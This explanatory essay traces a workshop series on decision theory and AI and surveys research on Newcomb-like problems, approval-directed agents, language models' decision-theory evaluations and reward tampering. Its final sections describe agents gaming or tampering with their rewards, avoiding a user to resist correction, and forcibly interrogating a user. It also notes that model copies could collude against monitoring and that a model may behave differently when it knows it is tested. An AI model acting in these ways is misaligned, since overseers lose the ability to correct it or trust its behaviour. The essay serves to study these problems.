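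The Canberra meeting moved further towards the social effects of AI. Humanising Machine Intelligence, the ANU project that hosted it, described it as a discussion of "the concerns raised by algorithmic decision making". LCFI lists nine speakers: Danks, who was returning; Joyce; the AI researchers Tom Dietterich and Toby Walsh; the philosophers Branden Fitelson, Anna Mahtani, Johanna Thoma and Annette Zimmermann; and Finnian Lattimore of the Gradient Institute in Australia. Hájek, Liu and Price were among the organisers, so with Joyce speaking, the main parties to the dispute about deliberation and prediction were all involved, just as Liu and Price were publishing their replies. The list gives no talk titles, so it is unclear whether they discussed the dispute.

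In his surviving slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich defined a robust system as one that stays safe and successful despite errors in its models, failing sensors, cyberattacks, operator mistakes and breakdowns in human teams. He looked for guidance in research by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control. This was a very different kind of safety research from MIRI's, because it dealt with the people and machinery around an AI system, which MIRI's idealised agents do not have.

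The description of the series also changed. In 2017 the organisers hoped to apply "the expertise of decision theory" to AI. The later general description, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the "decision sciences" and to a field "broadly construed". By 2021 the editors' examples of machine decisions were news feeds, sentencing and parole. Titles and mission statements are limited evidence, and the examples of Everitt and Dietterich show that interest in safety continued. But the 2019 meeting probably offered little on agents that read each other's source code.

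### The *Synthese* issue and the years after Canberra

The editors had planned a special issue of *Synthese* almost from the start. PhilEvents' *Synthese Special Issue on Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* set a deadline of 31 March 2018, four months before the Munich meeting. Some of the papers came from the workshops and others from this open call. The issue that appeared in 2021 had seven:

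| Authors | Subject |
|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | Which decision theory an agent follows when it seeks an overseer's approval |
| Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda | Rational choice with incomplete preferences |
| Zhang, Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu | Causal networks with indeterminate credences |
| Jens Kipper | Intelligence and data compression |
| Easwaran | A classification of Newcomb problems |
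| Stern | Causation and time |
| Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna | How learning systems might tamper with their own rewards |

Ahmed and the five MIRI-related speakers from 2015 did not write for the issue. Neither did Halpern, Ortega or Icard, so it contains little about bounded rationality, the subject of almost a third of the talks in July 2017.

Kipper argued in a paper that intelligence requires data compression. A chess program has a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, and a value function, which rates a position at a glance, much as a human player's intuition does. According to Kipper, a value function is a simpler and less accurate version of a lookup table, a list that gives the right answer for every position. This leads to a paradox, because people think that relying on intuition can be intelligent but that looking up an answer is not.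 Kipper resolved it by pointing out that an intuition compresses a vast number of cases into something small, which a complete table doesn't do. The argument also explains why limited resources matter to intelligence, since any limited system that solves complex problems has to compress.

Zaffalon and Miranda worked on the foundations of rational choice for agents who cannot always say which of two options they prefer. Earlier work had shown that two mathematical theories of such agents are equivalent when there are finitely many possible prizes, and Zaffalon and Miranda showed that this also holds when there are infinitely many. They also defended a requirement called conglomerability. Roughly, if an agent would accept a gamble whichever of several possibilities turned out to be true, she should accept it before she finds out. Some otherwise coherent agents violate this requirement when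 there are infinitely many possibilities, even though it sounds undeniable.

The pandemic stopped the Beijing meeting, but the editors wrote in 2021, "We will be back!" By then, Cambridge and Munich had begun a joint project of the same name, funded by the Cambridge-LMU Strategic Partnership. LMU Munich lists Hartmann and Jacob Stegenga, a Cambridge philosopher of science, as the project's team. Liu and the philosopher Rush Stewart organised the associated research group, according to LMU's Center for Advanced Studies (*Yang Liu, Ph.D*).

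The project held at least one workshop, in Munich in June 2022. Hartmann, Price and Stewart organised it with Timo Freiesleben and Tom Sterkenburg, and MCMP lists speakers from statistics, physics and computational linguistics as well as philosophy. Its subject was AI in science, and the University of Bonn's announcement mentions bias, explainability and the limits of empirical methods. It continued the series in name and funding, but was not a fourth workshop in it. In June 2026 the last entry on DECISION-AI's list was still the cancelled Beijing meeting.

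## Should a machine follow the decision theory that is right for people?

At the July 2017 workshop, Ramana Kumar suggested that decision theorists face two questions, although MIRI's researchers and the philosophers often argued about Newcomb's problem as if there were only one. His talk, "New Work for Decision Theorists", presented joint work with the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the abstract on DECISION-AI, decision theorists can try to discover the norms of instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to achieve one's goals. They can also choose decision procedures for AIs and institutions, and for people as far as they can change how they decide. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the most popular accounts of the norms, but Kumar and Kokotajlo thought both were clearly bad procedures to install.

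A norm, in this sense, is a standard for judging a choice, and a procedure is a way of making one. Moral philosophers often distinguish the two. A utilitarian thinks that the right act is the one that does the most good, but she may still advise doctors never to lie to their patients, because doctors who weigh up each lie will often misjudge it. Similarly, some governments refuse to pay ransoms even though paying may be best once a hostage has been taken, because a government that pays whenever that is best will face more kidnappings.

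Joyce and most other philosophers who defended CDT were defending a standard. MIRI's position is harder to classify, because Soares and Fallenstein (2015) also wanted a standard but judged the candidates partly by how a machine would fare if it followed them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they pointed out that nobody could run the ideal procedure they were trying to define. They wanted the definition because they doubted that people who cannot say what the best decision is, even in theory, are ready to build machines that approximate it.

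A year after Kumar's talk, Johannes Treutlein spoke in Munich on "How the Decision Theory of Newcomblike Problems Differs Between Humans and Machines". The programme from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2018) gives only the title. But Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, cites both talks for the point that the right theory for people may not be the right one to put in an AI. Oesterheld, who had written an unpublished paper with Treutlein, adds that this is because agents who follow CDT or EDT would sometimes choose to become slightly different kinds of agents.

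### A causalist builds a machine

Suppose an engineer who accepts CDT is building a machine to face Newcomb's problem for her. Once she finishes, a predictor will scan the machine's code and forecast its choice with 90% accuracy. If the predictor predicts that the machine will take only the opaque box, it will put $1,000,000 inside.

The engineer's choice of design affects what the predictor will find. If she builds a machine that takes one box, she causes a 90% chance that the box will be full, whereas building one that takes both causes a 90% chance that it will be empty. Suppose instead that the predictor studied the engineer last week, forecast what kind of machine she would build, and filled the box or left it empty accordingly. Nothing she builds today can change that, so she uses the same probability p of a full box for both designs.

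| When the predictor makes its forecast | Value of a one-boxing machine under CDT | Value of a two-boxing machine under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| After she builds the machine | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Before she chooses a design | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

She therefore prefers the one-boxing machine by $799,000 if the predictor has yet to scan, and the two-boxing machine by $1,000 if it has already scanned. Suppose she doesn't know which is true and has to pick one of these two designs. If t is the probability that the predictor has yet to scan, the one-boxing machine is better by $799,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t), which is positive whenever t is above 1 in 800.

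If the machine can find out when the forecast happened, the engineer can do slightly better with a design that takes one box if the scan came after she wrote its code and both boxes if it came before. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes this kind of machine. The machine takes account of a predictor's knowledge only if that knowledge results from the machine's own creation. Any further machines it builds use the same cutoff date, which is when the original CDT agent first wrote their ancestor's code. An AI that follows CDT and can edit its own code is in the engineer's position, so it would turn itself into a Son of CDT.

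Soares and Fallenstein found that timing matters in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program. If the copies already exist and a programmer can change only one of them, she should make it defect, since defecting earns it 1 more point whatever the other copy does. If she is writing the code that someone will later copy, she should make it cooperate, because both copies then get 2 points instead of 1.

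This argument supports Kumar's claim about CDT. Someone who accepts CDT as a standard, and expects predictors to examine her machine, should not install CDT in it. But she reaches that conclusion by applying CDT, so the argument can hardly show by itself that CDT is the wrong standard. Her choice of a design and the machine's choice of boxes are different acts, and only the first affects whether the box is filled.

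Derek Parfit gives an example of the same gap in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and the robber sees that threats will no longer work. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence, such as begging the robber to carry on hurting him, is still irrational. A causalist can likewise think that the one-boxing machine is sensible to build even though it then makes a foolish choice.

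Soares and Fallenstein did not accept this separation. They explained that a programmer should not write CDT into a program that someone is about to copy, then said that CDT is also "incorrect" at the moment of choice, because an agent facing an opponent certain to act identically does better to cooperate. A causalist would reject the second claim. She agrees about the programming and that pairs of cooperators do better than pairs of defectors, but she denies that either fact gives a copy, once it exists, a reason to cooperate.

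EDT has a similar gap between the standard and the procedure, although it doesn't appear in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. There, an engineer who follows EDT builds a one-boxing machine no matter when the prediction is made, since building it is good evidence that the box is full. The gap appears when both boxes are transparent. A machine that follows EDT can then see whether the million is there, so its choice is no longer evidence about that, and it takes both boxes. A predictor that expects this will usually leave the million out. The engineer would therefore prefer a machine that leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million.

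This doesn't mean she should install functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT machine takes one box whenever the predictor has accurately modelled its procedure, even if that happened before the engineer began work. By her own causal standard, that wastes $1,000 in the bottom row of the table. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that the Son of CDT is uglier than FDT, with an arbitrary date built into it. But the date isn't arbitrary to a causalist, because it marks when her design can start to make a difference. A procedure's ugliness is also only weak evidence against the standard used to choose it, as utilitarians who give doctors simple rules would probably agree.

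Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the date matters much more. A researcher obtains the code of a wealthy trading program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. The program can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If it follows CDT, it reasons that rewriting itself cannot change the old code, which the researcher is using for the forecast. It therefore treats the virus's release as something it can't affect, and if the virus is released, paying saves $50 million. So it remains a program that pays, the researcher foresees this, and the program loses $100 million, whereas a program that would have refused all along loses nothing.

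Oesterheld mentions that engineers could let the AI modify itself instead of choosing the right theory in advance. The blackmail case is a reason against this, at least if someone else might get the code first. An engineer who follows CDT and acts before the researcher has the code would make the program refuse, but the program, acting afterwards, would not make that change.

There may be a way to avoid the gap altogether. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores the idea that if the predictor works by simulating the machine, the machine can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Outside it, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000. Let s be the machine's credence that it is in the simulation, and suppose that it cares about what its real counterpart wins.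 Taking one box is better if $1,000,000 × s is more than $1,000 × (1 − s), which is true when s is above 1 in 1,001. The machine then takes one box while following CDT, without being rewritten. But a predictor that only uses a pattern in the code, or in the behaviour of similar machines, gives the machine much less reason to think that it is in a simulation.

### How often would the difference matter?

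R. A. Briggs presented a more deflationary view at the same workshop as Kumar. Briggs argued that decision theories rarely disagree in real-life cases, and that when they do, people can often change some other part of the problem's description instead of deciding between the theories.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. Two copies of a program that each want points for themselves will defect if they follow CDT. But suppose both copies work for the same company and want to maximise their total. The total is 4 points if both cooperate, 3 if one does, and 2 if neither does. Each copy adds a point by cooperating, whatever the other does, so cooperating is the right choice under both CDT and EDT. Calling this a prisoner's dilemma would misdescribe the programs' goals. Other cases disappear when the description includes later consequences. For example, breaking a promise may look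 profitable until one considers how customers will react when they hear about it.

Soares argued in 2014 that Newcomblike problems are the norm. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through their faces, habits and reputations, and others act on what they see. Soares gives the example of a job interview. A confident candidate gets a job worth $100,000 however she behaves in the interview. A shy candidate gets nothing if she is timid and loses $10 if she is bold, because the interviewers laugh at her. But only candidates who are going to be bold come across as confident. Once the interview starts, a candidate who follows CDT treats the impression she makes as already fixed. Being bold can't gain her anything and might lose her $10, so she decides to be timid. Since she is the sort of person who decides this way, she comes across as shy and doesn't get the job.

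A reader pointed out that a correlation between people's signals and their choices isn't enough to make a problem Newcomblike. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is correlated with cancer, but a different way of deciding would not have changed anyone's risk. The candidate's problem is Newcomblike only if a different way of deciding would have changed her manner. Soares accepted this and edited the post. The correction makes it harder to tell how common such problems are, because shyness may come from temperament and have little to do with what a person would decide in an interview.

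Soares also thought that people generally handle these situations well, because they care about honour, fairness and their reputations. Those concerns change the payoffs, and Briggs seems to have had this kind of redescription in mind. So the two may have disagreed less about ordinary life than their conclusions suggest. Soares counted a situation as Newcomblike if people treat someone differently because of what they know about how she decides, while Briggs counted the situations in which the theories still disagree once everything relevant has been described, and there are probably far fewer of those.

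The position is different for software. Oesterheld cited Briggs and accepted that the differences between theories are probably inconsequential in most situations, but pointed out that successful software normally exists in many copies. These copies now interact mostly in ways programmers have fixed in advance, though Oesterheld expected future systems to have more freedom. A program's code is also much easier to read than a person's character. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know it well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers match the move they expect, programs that cooperate do better on average than programs that defect.

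Briggs's redescriptions would still work for some of these machines. A company can give all copies of its program a common goal or keep the code secret, but it can do neither if it has sold the copies to rival firms or if the code is public.

Whether it matters that a problem is rare depends on which of Kumar's questions one is asking. Barnett makes this point in a footnote to *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford student thesis. Engineers choosing a theory to program into an AI can reasonably ignore a problem that the AI would never face. Philosophers looking for the ideal standard can't dismiss a problem on those grounds, any more than a mathematician can dismiss a counterexample because it involves a very large number. Briggs's argument is therefore strongest when the question is which theory to install. But machines also differ most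 from people on that question, since Barnett, too, thinks an AI is far more likely than a person is to meet copies of itself and opponents who have read its code.

An engineer could in principle work out how common Newcomblike decisions would have to be to justify a procedure that handles them, although nobody knows the real figures for any machine. For example, if the procedure costs an extra cent per decision and saves $1,000 in each Newcomblike case, it pays for itself once more than 1 decision in 100,000 is Newcomblike.

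### Is success the test of rationality?

The discussion so far allows the standard and the procedure to differ. Some philosophers think they should not, because a rational way of deciding just is one that tends to succeed. Preston Greene, who spoke at Newnham in 2015, defends a view of this kind in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Ahmed. Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing drugs. The pharmacist varies the treatment, controls for everything else and sees who recovers. The decision theorist does the same in thought experiments, where the description of the case determines the results.

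Greene's method is to describe what the agent believes, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average payoff for each option being tested. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is then about what to test. If the experiment compares acts, it holds the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If it compares decision theories, it assigns them to agents before the predictor studies anyone, and agents whose theory recommends taking one box end up much richer. This is still true when both boxes are transparent, a case in which followers of both CDT and EDT tend to end up poor. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so the agent should smoke on either test.

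Greene prefers to test theories by how well their followers do. We expect ignorance, weakness and bad luck to hold people back, but it would be odd if rationality did too. If two people have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, the one who tends to do better is plausibly the more rational. Greene does exclude some losses. If a demon kills everyone who believes in CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a drug in a trial doesn't count against the drug. Newcomb's predictor is different because it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason.

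Other philosophers had proposed similar theories, but Greene thinks that each falls short. David Gauthier advised people to carry out a plan if adopting it was best at some earlier time, but did not specify the time. Edward McClennen's agents stick to resolutions that they have actually made, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor after it has made its forecast. Christopher Meacham told agents to follow the strategy they would have chosen with their initial credences, before they had any evidence. A causalist must then judge, without any evidence, how likely it is that the predictor has yet to make its forecast. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy only if that probability is above about 0.001. The engineer faced the same problem, but she had some evidence. Greene thought that FDT might solve the problem because it doesn't refer to time,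 but left the question to further testing.

Bensinger thought that MIRI's work belonged to this tradition. In an online discussion, he said that MIRI was both proposing a theory that meets the success test and showing that the test is reasonable. He blamed FDT's presentation on its authors, AI researchers who did not know the philosophical literature well enough to place their theory in it. He also rejected the idea that people and machines need different theories. He thought that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain and a computer, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator.

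Bensinger is right that MIRI and Greene have the same motive, and Greene thanks Soares, Ahmed and Joyce for comments. But MIRI and Greene disagree about which cases test a decision theory. Suppose that a predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. An FDT agent still takes one box if the forecast depends on an accurate model of its procedure. Greene thinks that such a case tests the "agent generator", meaning whatever produced the agent, rather than the agent's decision theory, because adopting a different theory could not have affected the forecast. For a machine, the generator would be the engineer and her methods. So on Greene's view, part of what MIRI wanted from a theory of rational choice is a theory of how to build agents, which is close to Kumar's distinction.

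Those who reject the success test say that a useful disposition can still produce irrational acts. With transparent boxes, a one-boxing agent sees that she could take $1,001,000 but takes only $1,000,000. Leaving the other $1,000 gets her nothing she wants. Her disposition made her rich, but it can't benefit her any further, and a person who sees this has no reason to keep acting on it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this complaint about FDT, and William MacAskill objected that its proponents had compared a procedure with two standards.

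Greene replies that two-boxers should then admit that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem, without softening this by claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can admit this consistently, and it is less damaging for a person than it sounds, since people will rarely meet a predictor that good. An engineer has less reason to care who is right about the word "rational". If the scan comes after she builds the machine, she will build one that one-boxes, whether she thinks it chooses well or is merely profitable.

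Success is also hard to define. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026), a statistician at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, criticises decision theorists on both sides for saying that one theory outperforms another without saying what they are measuring. He proposes measuring how well a population would do if an intervention, such as education, made everyone in it follow a given theory. On this measure, and under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one, "personal decision theory", in which each agent estimates what would happen to her in particular if she took each option, and chooses the option with the best estimate.

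The measure makes explicit that someone intervenes from outside, as an engineer does, but the result can still depend on when they intervene. If teachers convert a whole population to one-boxing before the predictor studies it, 90% of the people will find a million dollars in the box. If the teachers arrive after the predictor has filled the boxes, every pupil who would otherwise have taken both boxes loses $1,000.

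## What did AI safety researchers publish through the workshops?

AI safety researchers wrote two of the seven papers in the *Synthese* issue, both about machines that pursue a score. Caspar Oesterheld, then at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, asked which decision theory such a machine ends up following. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind asked how to stop such a machine from interfering with the score.

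Oesterheld asks how anyone could put a given decision theory into a machine, or tell which one a machine already has. The paper cites the workshop talks by Briggs, Kumar and Treutlein, but leaves aside which theory people should want in an AI. The journal received it in January 2018, six months before Treutlein spoke in Munich, so Oesterheld must have added the reference to Treutlein's talk during revision. Oesterheld thanks Treutlein and Everitt in the acknowledgements.

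### An agent that works for a score

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. An overseer scores each action such an agent takes, and the agent chooses the action it expects to score highest. It doesn't pursue any outcome in the world for its own sake. Oesterheld uses this as a model of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. In this model, the reward function is the overseer.

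The model is a causal graph in Pearl's sense, where A is the agent's act and H is the history of the world. Part of H lies in the agent's causal past and may have influenced the act, like the state that Newcomb's predictor studied. Another part lies in the agent's causal future, which the act can affect. The overseer sees the act and makes an observation O of the world. She also knows everything the agent knows, and may have extra information E about how to reward the agent. From all this she calculates the reward, R.

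Her aim is to estimate U(H), the value of that history to the people who designed the system. She can do this in two ways:

EDT overseer: R = E[U(H) | a, O, E]

CDT overseer: R = E[U(H) | do(a), O, E]

The agent then has the same choice when it predicts its reward. It can maximise E[R | a], as EDT recommends, or E[R | do(a)], as CDT recommends. So the system contains two decision theories, which may differ.

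Suppose the agent has just taken both boxes and a causalist overseer cannot see what was in them. She agrees with everyone else that the opaque box was probably empty, so the first formula gives her the most accurate estimate of how well the agent did. But if she rewards the agent by that formula, she teaches it to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To teach it to take both, she has to report a figure she doesn't believe.

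### Whose theory wins?

The answer depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the boxes are the usual ones and the predictor is right 90% of the time. In the first case, the overseer counts the agent's winnings before she scores it. If she sees $1,000,000, she has nothing left to estimate, and both of her formulas give 1,000,000. Her decision theory therefore makes no difference, and the agent faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It takes one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT.

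In the second version, the money goes directly to something the designers care about, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she follows EDT, she awards 900,000 points for one box and 101,000 for two. If she follows CDT and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she awards 500,000 points for one box and 501,000 for two. Because the agent's act now causes its reward, the agent faces a choice between two known scores rather than Newcomb's problem, and EDT and CDT agents both take the higher score.

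| What the overseer sees | Agent follows | Overseer follows | Boxes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT | EDT | Both |
| The money | CDT | CDT | Both |
| The money | EDT | EDT | One |
| The money | EDT | CDT | One |
| Only the act | CDT | EDT | One |
| Only the act | CDT | CDT | Both |
| Only the act | EDT | EDT | One |
| Only the act | EDT | CDT | Both |

The general proof relies on the law of total expectation, which says that the average of the estimates you expect to have after learning more equals the estimate you have now. In the first kind of case, the observation tells the overseer so much that the act adds nothing, so she gets the same figure whether she conditions on a or on do(a). One formula can therefore replace the other. For a CDT agent with an EDT overseer:

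E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(e, o | do(a)) × E[U(H) | a, o, e]

= Σ P(e, o | do(a)) × E[U(H) | do(a), o, e]

= E[U(H) | do(a)]

The last line is what a CDT agent would maximise if it cared about U directly. In the second kind of case, the reward depends only on the act and on E, and E is independent of the act. Observing the act and setting it by intervention then tell the agent the same thing about its reward, so E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a]. If the overseer follows CDT, both are equal to

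Σ P(e) × E[U(H) | do(a), e] = E[U(H) | do(a)]

and if she follows EDT, the same steps lead to E[U(H) | a]. Christiano had already mentioned that the overseer's theory prevails in this second kind of case, but had not proved it.

Oesterheld works out only these two extremes. For cases in between, the same numbers suggest that, at these stakes, the agent nearly always takes one box if either it or the overseer uses EDT. Suppose the agent thinks the overseer will see the money with probability q and otherwise only the act. With a CDT agent and an EDT overseer, taking one box gains 799,000 points if she sees only the act and loses 1,000 if she sees the money, so the agent takes one box unless q is above 799 in 800. With an EDT agent and a CDT overseer, the agent takes one box whenever q is above 1 in 800.

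Designers who want to leave the decision theory to the overseer should have her score each act before she learns how it turned out. Her scores will be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the act and the world, the designers have to get both decision theories right. A similar difference exists in language model training. A person who rates a model's advice on the page is close to an overseer who sees only the act, while a test that runs the model's code and checks the output is closer to an overseer who looks at the outcome.

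The result covers only single decisions, though a single decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It leaves out learning and assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and is known to follow either CDT or EDT. It also excludes the purely logical link between two copies of a program, the case MIRI cared about most, because ordinary causal graphs cannot represent it. Oesterheld expected the result to still hold if the graphs included a node for the shared algorithm's output, as MIRI's do.

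### Which theory does training produce?

Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes the learning algorithms that engineers use. In an unpublished 2018 paper, Oesterheld argued that doing what has worked well in the past leads to EDT. But in 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argued that systems seeking reward will probably follow CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 summarises the reason: many learning algorithms select for actions that cause high reward.

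A learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly shows how both could be right. It picks at random, taking one box half the time at first, and then favours whichever act has paid better. If the predictor foresees 90% of its individual picks, one box pays $900,000 on average and two boxes pay $101,000, so the learner comes to take one. If the predictor knows only the learner's odds, it at first fills the box half the time regardless of the pick, so one box pays $500,000 on average and two boxes pay $501,000. The learner then takes two boxes more and more often, the predictor fills the box less and less often, and the learner ends up with about $1,000 a round. The result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the outcome of a random device, which is the test Price proposed in 2011 for deciding which correlations should count.

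Theory alone won't settle what language models do, because they learn from human writing, including writing about Newcomb's problem, as well as from reward. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for testing them. Some measure understanding, for instance by asking what CDT recommends in a given case. Others measure attitude by asking what the model would do where CDT and EDT disagree. Models that understood the theories better tended to favor EDT more. Anthropic repeated the test on its recent models and got the same result. It also found that giving a model more computation to think about each question raised both its understanding and its agreement with EDT.

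This result is weaker support for Ahmed and Price than it seems, because the questions were designed to separate EDT from CDT, and FDT gives the same answer as EDT to almost all of them. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Mythos 5, when allowed to think for as long as possible, mentioned FDT in most of them. In 102 transcripts the model worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of these it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

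One of those 12 was a blackmail puzzle. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal is going to cost the agent $150 million, or the agent is going to pay. An agent that has received the letter and pays can be sure that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, which is what Mythos 5 did.

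Anthropic took this as a sign that its models may be moving towards FDT, and that their agreement with EDT is a by-product. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody has expert answers for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count relies on the model's own opinion. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model may have answered as it did partly because it knew it was being tested. The answers of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit the idea less well. In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, Emery Cooper of the dataset's team went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Cooper judged that FDT agrees with EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT cannot explain those answers. Cooper found only three on which the two theories clearly disagree, including one where they disagree only because the question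 names EDT. The team tentatively plans to add more questions on which EDT disagrees with updateless theories such as FDT.

This research concerns what models say they would do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even against a player described as 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less as the score rose, and never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

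Many of the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same move. Most models that calculated the expected payoffs assumed that a player who doesn't match their move will defect. With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's example (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), cooperating at a score of X is then worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few models assumed instead that a player who doesn't match will make the opposite move. Defecting is then worth X + 3(1 − X), and cooperating is better only above 75%. The models' reasons were mostly selfish. As the score rose, up to 96% of their reasoning included the idea that similar players will choose alike, while concern for the players' joint welfare was rare.

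Most of these models act on correlations that they should ignore under CDT, but they often disregard where the correlation comes from. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An evidentialist should care about a similarity score only if it is evidence about what the other player will do, so these models seem to have learned to cooperate with similar players without fully learning why similarity matters.

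Models that cooperate with their copies without communicating could avoid wasteful conflicts. But they could also collude, which Anthropic points out would make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

### Getting at the score itself

Oesterheld's agent takes the scoring system as given, but a capable agent might score higher by changing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent would have a reason to make such a change, and how to design an agent that wouldn't.

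They distinguish tampering from gaming. An agent games its reward when it finds a way to score well that the designers failed to rule out. It tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the score, either by changing the reward function, the program that turns information into a number, or by corrupting the information that goes in. Rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres, and forgot to eat, were doing something like changing the reward function. A self-driving car would be corrupting the information if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to have arrived, then stopped driving.

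Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. This is a causal graph like the ones in CDT, with special symbols for the agent's decisions and for the rewards it wants. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. An agent has an instrumental goal of causing something if it can cause it and doing so would increase its reward. In the diagram, that requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the thing in question, to a reward. The agent has no reason to interfere if there is no such path, but a path doesn't prove that it has a reason, since an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

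A second rule applies when something affects the rewards only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence it is then to make it more informative, as someone might clean a window to see out.

An ordinary learning agent fails the first test. Its act can change its reward function, and the reward function affects its later rewards. The running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

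d × (diamonds in the area) + r × (rocks in the area)

The designers want d to be 1 and r to be −1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can correct this by walking over a square where the user stands. It can also walk over two other squares that flip d and r between 1 and −1. The table compares five designs in a case where one diamond and two rocks are within reach. "Intended score" means diamonds minus rocks.

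| Design | What the agent does | Score per step by its own count | Intended score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Sets d and r to 1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function, plans for changes to it | Avoids the user, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward function, ignores changes to it | Passes the user, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Learns what the user wants | Goes to the user first, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
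| Asks what the user would have chosen | Predicts the correction, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The second and third designs start from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 idea for programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. At step k, the agent judges all future states by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. It maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ the reward function's settings at step t. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving itself a more generous function later.

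But this creates another problem when an agent rewarded for rocks predicts that the user will switch its reward to diamonds. The agent expects its later self to undo its work, so it avoids the user and keeps the wrong reward function. In the example, this is worse for the user than the tampering was. The third design fixes this by having the agent plan as if its present reward function would guide all its future acts, even though that may be false. The agent then expects to lose nothing from a correction, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Stuart Armstrong, who had spoken at Newnham, used the same idea with Laurent Orseau in 2016 to make agents that don't resist interruption. The designer has to choose between an agent that protects its goals against accidents and one that lets people change them.

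The last two designs make the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence. In one, the agent treats the user's wishes as a fixed unknown and everything the user says or does as evidence about them. In the other, the agent predicts what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then optimizes that function. Both designs let the agent prepare for corrections that haven't happened yet, which the third design does not. Both also give the agent a reason to seek information, which is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. Either agent can also ignore a real correction, the first if it wrongly judges the correction uninformative, and the second if the user would not have made the correction under the harmless policy.

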